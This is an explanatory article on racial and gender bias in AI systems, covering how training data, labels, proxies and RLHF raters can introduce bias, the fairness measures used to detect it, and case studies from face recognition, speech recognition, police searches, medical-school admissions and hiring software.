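# Racial and gender bias in AI systems, and whether human feedback passes on the prejudices of raters

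## What it means for an AI system to be biased, and how bias can get in

Racial and gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency of some AI systems to treat people differently, and often worse, because of their race or gender. Researchers have documented it in software that recognises faces, screens job applicants, allocates health care, makes pictures and answers questions. Companies train chatbots partly on the judgements of paid raters, who have prejudices like anyone else. One question is whether the models learn those prejudices. Another is whether the known cases of biased AI, which come from very different kinds of system, share a cause. Both questions depend on how such systems learn and on what "bias" means, since the word has several meanings and a system is often biased in one sense but not in another.

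### How a system learns

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build a filter for unwanted email, for example, developers collect many messages, called the training data, and give each one a label, "spam" or "not spam". They also choose an objective, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. Here it could be the share of messages on which the filter's guess matches the label. During training, the filter makes a guess about a message, and a program compares the guess with the label and slightly adjusts the filter's internal numbers so that a similar guess would be closer next time. After many rounds, the filter can sort messages that were not in the training data.

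A spam filter learns to predict the labels in its training data, whether or not they are right. If the people who labelled the messages marked every one from a particular country as spam, a filter that does the same will score perfectly against those labels. Developers also often have no record of what they care about, so they train on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, as health spending can stand in for illness. Data can also contain proxies that nobody chose. A first name is a fairly good proxy for gender, so deleting the gender column from a set of job applications does not remove gender from the data.

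A chatbot goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the word that actually comes next serves as the label. The resulting base model continues text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of questions paired with example answers, so that it learns to reply the way they want.

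The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters, who usually work from written instructions, read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict what raters would think of it. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Raters therefore read only a small part of the output that shapes the finished chatbot. The reward model extends their judgements to the rest, and can extend their prejudices too.

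### Difference, unfairness and prejudice

A system can be called biased because its outputs differ systematically between groups, or because it treats people unfairly. A model that estimates the risk of breast cancer is biased only in the first sense. It gives women far higher scores than men, which is correct because men rarely develop the disease. A clinic that uses these scores to decide whom to screen does not treat men unfairly, and it would do more harm if it used a model that gave everyone the same score.

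In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum included both senses in an early definition. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They considered discrimination unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The definition excludes systematic errors without unfair outcomes, as well as single unfair accidents, such as a crash that destroys one applicant's file. Measurement can establish that a difference is systematic, but people who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether the grounds for it are reasonable.

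Prejudice is an attitude that a person holds towards a group, whereas a system's bias is a pattern in its output, and either can exist without the other. A rater who dislikes a group may still choose the more accurate of two answers about tax law, while one with no ill will may prefer formal prose and so give lower ratings to answers in a dialect that one group speaks more than others do. For a rater's prejudice to reach a chatbot, it has to change the ratings, the change has to be consistent enough for the reward model to learn, and training then has to change the chatbot's answers accordingly. Any of these steps can fail, so evidence that raters are prejudiced does not by itself show that the chatbot is biased.

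American employment law has long been divided over whether discrimination requires intent or only unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even where the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, reads the law much more narrowly. It accepts unequal effects only as a way of uncovering likely intentional discrimination, and argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves. Software has no intentions, so on this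 reading a biased hiring tool would raise the question of whether the employer using it likely meant to discriminate.

### Three measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure of bias is the difference between groups in how often the system is wrong. Suppose a face-matching system checks 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and makes 18 errors in group A and 20 in group B. Its error rate is 2% for A and 20% for B. The overall rate is only 3.8%, so if the developer publishes that figure alone, the system will appear to work for nearly everybody.

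Two groups can have equal error rates and still be treated unequally, because errors differ in kind. Suppose a lending model is wrong about 10 applicants in every 100 in both groups. In group A, all ten errors are loans to people who fail to repay, and in group B, all ten are refusals of people who would have repaid. Only group B has reason to complain, but the error rates are the same, so careful studies count wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals separately. A more basic problem is that an "error" here means a disagreement with the label. If the labels record the decisions of a prejudiced manager, a system that copies the manager perfectly has an error rate of zero.

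Another measure compares how often each group gets the good outcome, regardless of whether the decisions are correct. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with other agencies in 1978. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describe it as a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, and add that it does not permit 20% discrimination. The agencies preferred it to a test of statistical significance because such tests often fail to confirm even a large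 real difference when an employer hires few people.

The same document explains where the ratio misleads. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio can look healthy even if the process rejects one group at a much higher rate. The agencies give the example of a ban on applicants with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. With small numbers, the ratio can instead exaggerate a difference. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 75% and the rule flags the process. Had the employer hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the hiring rate would have been higher for Black applicants.

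Disparities between combinations of race and gender can also go undetected. The guidelines call for comparing men with women and racial groups with one another, but the EEOC saw no obligation to compare, say, Black women with white men. It reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Such an impact is still possible. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 40 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 40 white women. The selection rate is 30% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so every ratio the guidelines call for is 100%, even though Black women are selected at half the rate of Black men.

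Under the version of the regulation then in force (EEOC, 2024), agencies usually did not examine the separate steps of a selection process if its final result showed no adverse impact. An automated résumé filter that rejected too many women could therefore go unexamined if later interviews restored the balance.

In law, a low ratio of selection rates only begins the inquiry. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the complainant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists took the ratio out of this procedure, renamed it the disparate impact metric and built it into popular fairness software. A ratio of 82% is above the four-fifths threshold, but it does not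 show that a system is lawful or fair.

The rule has since lost its legal standing. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements might apply to hiring tools that use AI. But the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, and the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them in December, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a news item from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Liability for disparate impact rests separately on Title VII itself, which Congress amended in 1991 to set out how such claims proceed. For that reason, Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis for employers, advised them to keep monitoring their results. Researchers can still use the 80% line as a yardstick.

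Error rates and selection rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a system is biased. Suppose half the applicants in group A can do a job but only a quarter of those in group B can, perhaps because fewer of them had access to the training. A screening tool that made no errors would select 50% of A and 25% of B, and so fail the four-fifths rule badly. To raise the ratio of B's selection rate to A's from 50% to 80%, the tool would have to reject qualified people in A, accept unqualified people in B, or both. Further testing can't settle which measure should take priority, because that depends on what one thinks the employer owes to people who never got the training.

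The matched-pair test avoids the problem of differing qualifications by giving the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of race or gender and comparing the results. Suppose a researcher submits each of 500 résumés twice, once under a name common among white men and once under a name common among Black men. The tool scores both versions equally in 300 cases, the "white" version higher in 140, and the "Black" version higher in 60. Chance variation would split those 200 unequal pairs roughly in half. Since only the name changed, it must account for the lopsided split. This test gives stronger evidence about cause than either of the other measures.

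The same design also limits the test. A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, so the researcher may not know which of them produced the effect. The result also holds only for the signs the researcher varied, and a tool that ignores names may still respond to a dialect or a women's college. Most seriously, the test cannot detect a penalty on something that both versions share. A tool that marks down gaps in employment will harm women who took time off to raise children, but changing the name on the résumé leaves the gap in place, so both versions get the same score. Comparing selection rates among real applicants could reveal that harm.

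### The routes by which bias enters

Bias can enter a system at several points in its construction:

- If the training data contain few people of some group, the system has little from which to learn about them and tends to make more mistakes on them.
- If the labels record past human decisions, the system learns to repeat those decisions, including the unjust ones.
- If the objective rewards success at predicting a poor proxy, the system can do exactly what its developers specified and still shortchange a group for whom the proxy is misleading.
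- If the text and pictures in the training data portray groups in stereotyped ways, a model that learns to reproduce such material learns the stereotypes with it.
- If raters consistently prefer answers that favour one group or one manner of speaking, RLHF can build that preference into the model.

In an early classification, Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three categories. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears only once people use a system. Past decisions, stereotyped text and raters' preferences all fit fairly easily under preexisting bias. A badly chosen objective is harder to place, because the developer may simply have picked a convenient measure, with no prejudice or technical limit involved. The list above stops at the end of training, so it leaves out emergent bias, which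 can occur when a buyer applies a tool built for one population to another.

The source of a bias is hard to identify from a finished product alone. If a chatbot describes nurses as women and engineers as men, the pattern could have come from the pretraining text, from the example answers, or from raters who found such descriptions natural, and the output would look the same in each case. To tell these sources apart, researchers need access to the base model, the preference data and the reward model. Companies often keep these private, so there is less public evidence about what raters contribute than about bias in finished systems.

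## Too few examples of some people: face recognition and speech recognition

Training usually aims for a low average error, and a small group has little effect on the average. Suppose a developer trains a system on photographs of 95 people from group A and 5 from group B. The first version makes 2 mistakes in group A and 3 in group B, an average error of 5%. The second makes 5 mistakes in group A and 1 in group B, an average of 6%. Training favors the first version because its average error is lower, even though it fails on 60% of group B and only about 2% of group A.

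In general, with this mixture of people:

average error = 0.95 × (error rate in A) + 0.05 × (error rate in B)

Suppose 95% of the people a system is tested on belong to group A and 5% to group B. A fall of one percentage point in A's error rate then offsets a rise of 19 points in B's, leaving the overall error rate unchanged. A system that failed on everyone in group B and nobody in group A would still be right 95% of the time.

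Developers can change the objective so that each mistake on group B counts 19 times, which gives the two groups equal weight. Training then no longer favours neglecting group B, but five faces still show very little about how faces in the group vary. A system can memorise them and then fail on a new face, and only more examples will fix that. In a 2020 dispute over a face-sharpening program, people also disagreed about whether to blame the data or the objective.

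An average also counts every mistake equally, whether it is offensive or only confuses two breeds of dog. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by their contents, had labelled photographs of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. A shortage of Black faces in the training data is a plausible cause, but Google did not release the data, so this has not been established. When Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill tested the app for *The New York Times* in 2023, it still could not find gorillas in pictures that contained them.

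### Gender Shades

The best-known measurements of unequal errors come from gender classification, in which software guesses a person's gender from a photograph without identifying them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began with the photo collections that developers used for testing. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still score 95.6%.

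Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many members are women and skin colour differs widely between the African and Nordic parliaments. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The last column of the table gives the results of a follow-up audit in 2018.

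| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have produced the same pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern held there too. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African portraits and no one else.

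Skin colour alone does not explain the results, because Face++ did better on darker men than on lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rarer in the training data. None of the companies described its training data, so this too is an inference.

A follow-up audit suggests that the problem was fixable. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, which they did within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on the same group. The contrast suggests that bad publicity prompted the repairs. The results are weaker evidence of how well the new versions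 worked on other people, because the original test set was available to download and a company could have tuned its product to those faces.

### Speech recognition

Software that turns speech into text can fail in the same way if its training recordings contain few speakers of a dialect. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Allison Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. The average rate across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A transcript with an error rate of 50% or more is close to useless, and error rates were that high for more than a fifth of the clips from Black speakers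 but under 2% of those from white speakers.

The systems' errors could have come from the grammar of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, or from its sounds. To find out which, Koenecke and colleagues compared short, identically worded phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large on these phrases, which suggests the problem was in the part of the software that interprets sound. Error rates were also higher for speakers who used more features of the dialect. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region may account for some of the difference. As with the gender classifiers, the companies kept their training data secret. Koenecke and colleagues recommended training on more recordings of AAE.

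### One threshold, unequal false matches

Amazon objected in 2019 that tests of gender classification cannot be used to judge the accuracy of face recognition, which it said was a different technology with different training data. The objection is partly right, because software can misclassify a woman as a man without confusing her with another woman. Buolamwini and Gebru had left recognition to future work. But their results gave a reason to test it, because developers train both kinds of software on collections of faces, and those collections can have too few examples of the same groups of people.

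Face recognition has two uses. Verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification compares one photograph with a whole database, called a gallery, and returns the closest matches. In both cases, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how similar two lists are. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses.

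Using the same threshold for everyone can still produce very unequal error rates. Suppose the similarity scores of pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, centred on 40 in group A and 50 in group B. A threshold of 80 is four standard deviations above the centre for group A, so about 1 pair of strangers in 32,000 will exceed it. It is only three above the centre for group B, so about 1 pair in 740 will. The average score is only 10 points higher in group B, but false matches are about 43 times as common.

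The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition, says this kind of displacement is why false matches vary between groups even in good photographs. According to *FRTE Demographics*, its online summary of results, too few training images of a group can cause the displacement. The network then learns less about what tells those faces apart. Misses depend much more on photography. For example, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and more training data will not restore detail that the camera did not capture.

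NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested face recognition directly, comparing false matches and misses by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million photographs. In verification, false matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm.

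Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST gave every algorithm the same photographs, so the gap in the others cannot come from Asian faces being inherently harder to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that the Asian developers trained on more Asian faces. NIST could not confirm this, because it does not see the algorithms' training data.

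*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same study. It pointed out that error rates in verification were generally below 1%, so one group's rate can be many times another's while both are very small. It also noted that NIST found no detectable difference in false matches in six suppliers' search algorithms. These results show that face recognition doesn't have to be biased. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reprinted NIST's observation that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. But the results for those six suppliers are little guide to how fair a system is if a police force or shop bought it from another supplier.

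More recent figures show large gains in overall accuracy and much less progress on unequal false matches. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. Yet most of the verification algorithms that developers have submitted to NIST since 2019 still have false-match rates that vary between groups. For one algorithm from 2023, at a single threshold, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times as high. NIST calculated these rates by comparing people of the same sex, age group and country, who falsely match far more often than strangers picked at random. Some Chinese algorithms, however, had low false-match rates on Chinese faces.

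Progress has been clearer in the separate task of estimating age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms.

### Searching a database

A low false-match rate can still cause many errors in a search, because one search involves a comparison with everyone in the gallery. If the gallery holds N people and the false-match rate is f, then a search for somebody who is not in it will return at least one false match with probability

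1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when N × f is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks each visitor against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false-match rate of one in a million, about 1 innocent visitor in 2,000 will match someone on the list. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino will wrongly flag about five of them.

In another of Grother's examples, the gallery contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger, and nobody matches across groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, about 200 people from the smaller group and 8 from the larger will match somebody. Adding more people from the smaller group to the gallery would widen the gap. If police arrest members of one group more often and keep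 their photographs, that group will therefore get more false matches, in addition to any caused by faults in the software.

This arithmetic does not apply to some search algorithms, because their false matches do not grow in proportion to the size of the gallery, so NIST also measures searches directly. With one algorithm in Grother's talk, about 1 in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery returned a different East Asian woman. For East European men, the figure was about 1 in 1,300.

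Police investigators often use no score threshold, so the software gives them a fixed number of candidates, however low the scores, and an officer reviews the list. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and only the officer's judgement can prevent a mistake. Most people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers, and Grother notes that software has a particular advantage when the reviewer is tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group.

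Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had run a face recognition search on a poor still from the shop's security video, and it returned his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000, and the police agreed not to arrest anyone or hold a photo line-up based on a face search alone. These rules address the human part of the process, because a line-up built around a lookalike can lead a witness to repeat the software's mistake.

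The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. Calculating an error rate would require knowing the number of searches. A single arrest also doesn't show that the software was biased, because a blurred image and a careless investigator could lead to the wrongful arrest of anyone.

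Evidence of a pattern is stronger for Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

### The British police tests

In Britain, police can search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the search algorithm, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often a search returned somebody when the person in the photograph was not in the database. Quinn, reporting for the technology news site Digit, gives the rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. A search for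 a Black person was therefore more than 130 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. The gap depends on the threshold for a match, and the Home Office acknowledged it only for some settings, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025).

Officials had known about the problem for more than a year, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed from internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, had ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The digest Briefly, which carried the same story, reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56%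 to 14%. The harm to investigations was smaller than that drop suggests, since some of the lost matches would have been false. Still, forces had an incentive to accept more errors, which fell mostly on Black and Asian people.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament on 15 December that the government had already acted on the findings, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, *Police* (2025).

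The Home Office's longer-term remedy is a different algorithm. It had commissioned a test of Idemia's software for a new national face-matching service, reported no statistically significant bias in it, and planned operational trials for early 2026. In January 2026, before a government consultation on new legal rules for face recognition closed in February, ministers announced that they would increase the number of police vans that scan passers-by for wanted people to 50.

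With the old software, police could reduce false matches only by raising the threshold, which also gave them fewer leads. An algorithm that gives lower scores to photos of different people, in every group, lets police set a threshold strict enough to protect Black and Asian people from false matches while losing fewer genuine ones.

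## Copying past decisions: hiring and admissions software

More training examples do not help if the examples record unfair decisions. St George's Hospital Medical School in London had this problem decades before companies began using AI to hire. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants, hoping to save the selectors work and make their choices more consistent. He studied how they decided whom to interview, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with their gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

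The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the finding and changed its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

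According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database, up to 60 of the 2,000 or so applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school offered places to about 70% of the people it interviewed, so if those 60 had done as well as the rest, up to about 40 people a year lost a place.

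Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reflected existing bias. Its close match with the selectors is weak evidence for this. Discrimination changed the outcome for at most 3% of applicants, so a program that didn't discriminate might have matched the selectors nearly as well. Franglen's use of the selectors' own choices to set the program's rules is stronger evidence. A later study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, also suggests that selectors elsewhere were reacting to names. Among 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did.

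The school's student numbers did not reveal the bias. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody could compare those figures with the share among applicants because the form did not record race. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report it. Collier recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) that colleagues ostracised him for reporting it and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship.

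### How a model learns a preference from a record

Franglen matched the selectors' decisions by hand. A machine learning model trained to predict past human decisions learns to match them automatically, whether or not they were prejudiced. It can't learn to correct managers' mistakes from a firm's records, because these show how well the people hired performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done. A model trained only on those records has little other information to learn from, whereas a chatbot asked to rank résumés has learned from a great deal of other text.

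A hiring model can learn to prefer men even if the firm treated its applicants equally, depending on the comparison group used in training. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied to a firm, and it hired 90 of the men and 10 of the women. A model trained to predict which applicants were hired would learn no preference for men from this mostly male record, because men and women each had a one-in-ten chance. But if developers instead train the model to tell the firm's current staff from people in general, it learns to treat being male as a sign of a good candidate, because the staff are 90% male and the comparison group is about half male.

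### Why deleting the gender column fails

The obvious repair is to remove gender from the data. Take a firm that received applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and hired 400 of the men and 200 of the women. Its developers delete the gender column and train a model to predict, from the rest of each résumé, whom the managers hired. Three details are more common in one gender than in the other:

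| Detail on the résumé | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A college that few men attend | 5% | 20% |
| A netball club | 10% | 30% |
| The verb "executed" | 60% | 30% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the managers ignored these details and that, within each gender, having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another. The résumés that mention the college and the club but do not use the verb come from 42 women (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.70) and 2 men (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40). The managers hired 20% of women and 40% of men, so about 21% of this group got a job. Another 681 résumés, 513 of them from men, use the verb but mention neither the college nor the club. About 35% of that group got a job.

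The model learns these hiring rates because they are the best predictions it can make. Suppose the firm forwards every applicant whose predicted chance is above the average of 30%. Only people who use the verb and mention neither the college nor the club get through, and they make up 51% of the men and 17% of the women. The managers had hired women at half the rate of men, but the model passes them at a third of the rate, even though it has no gender column. The gap grows because a cut-off turns small differences in score into a yes or a no.

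Deleting the college and the club as well does not solve the problem. People who used the verb still had a hiring rate of 33%, against 27% for everyone else, so the firm would forward 60% of the men and 30% of the women, the same ratio as in the managers' original decisions. The developers need to know the applicants' gender when they test the model to notice any of this, even if they leave gender out of training. The Commission for Racial Equality reached a similar conclusion about St George's and recommended that the national application form start asking about racial origin.

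### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon tried this kind of repair on a recruiting tool that it later dropped. Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from a Reuters report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They said that Amazon had been building the software since 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

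The models had learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One source said the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The models gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants had. This is statistically reasonable, since a skill that everyone lists cannot distinguish applicants, but it makes the score depend more on wording.

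Dastin did not report exactly what the models had to predict. They may have copied biased hiring decisions or compared Amazon's mostly male candidates with some other group. The usual explanation, that the tool was biased because most of the résumés came from men, is therefore incomplete.

Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but the sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. Gender bias was only part of the reason. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random.

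Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied on them alone. Nobody has published the size of the penalty, and nobody outside Amazon has tested the models, so it is impossible to say how many women the tool would have held back or whether any woman lost a job because of it.

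### Hiring by computer game

Much better evidence exists about a product that employers did use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the results of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. These came from about 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that did not let it edit or block the research.

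Applicants play up to 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics has at least 50 current employees in the role play the same games, then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. An applicant who plays like the employees gets a high score. The model's training label is whether someone already works for the firm, so it could pick up the effects of past hiring decisions without being trained on the decisions themselves.

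The researchers tested each position separately, using the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough people who had stated their race to run the test. The tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of these positions, or about 82. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, and the same procedure found an adverse impact on white applicants in only 0.5% of positions. The positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants were popular: they received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the tool had an adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

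If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced, 11,513 from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. Most applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect the true total to be higher.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the results for all positions and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. The pooled figures support that finding, since the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, shows how pooling can hide a problem. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and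 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance jobs. It recommends half of each group overall, but the ratio in finance is 60%. Grouping the real positions into broad occupations hid the effect almost as well, because the combined ratios fell below 80% only in architecture and engineering.

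The disparities show that removing familiar proxies, such as a first name, a women's college or a netball club, is not enough. A game records none of these, but a difference between groups in how people play can have the same effect. The disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried hard to prevent them. Before release, the company tested each model on a sample of people from its database, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each racial group, and released the model only if the results satisfied the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected the company's code and confirmed this in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The company funded the audit and four of its employees were co-authors, but the auditors stated that the company had not altered their methods or results.

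The two studies can both be right, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the people in the database. A model that recommends Black and white players at similar rates in a general sample can still recommend them at different rates among applicants for a finance job. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The company told the auditors that it also tested models on real applicants after release, but the audit did not cover that claim.

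The study did not measure how good the applicants were, so it cannot show whether the tool turned away people who would have done well. It also does not show that human recruiters would have been fairer. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which economists sent large American firms 83,000 fictitious applications and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two percentages measure different things, but the experiment shows that ordinary hiring can also discriminate.

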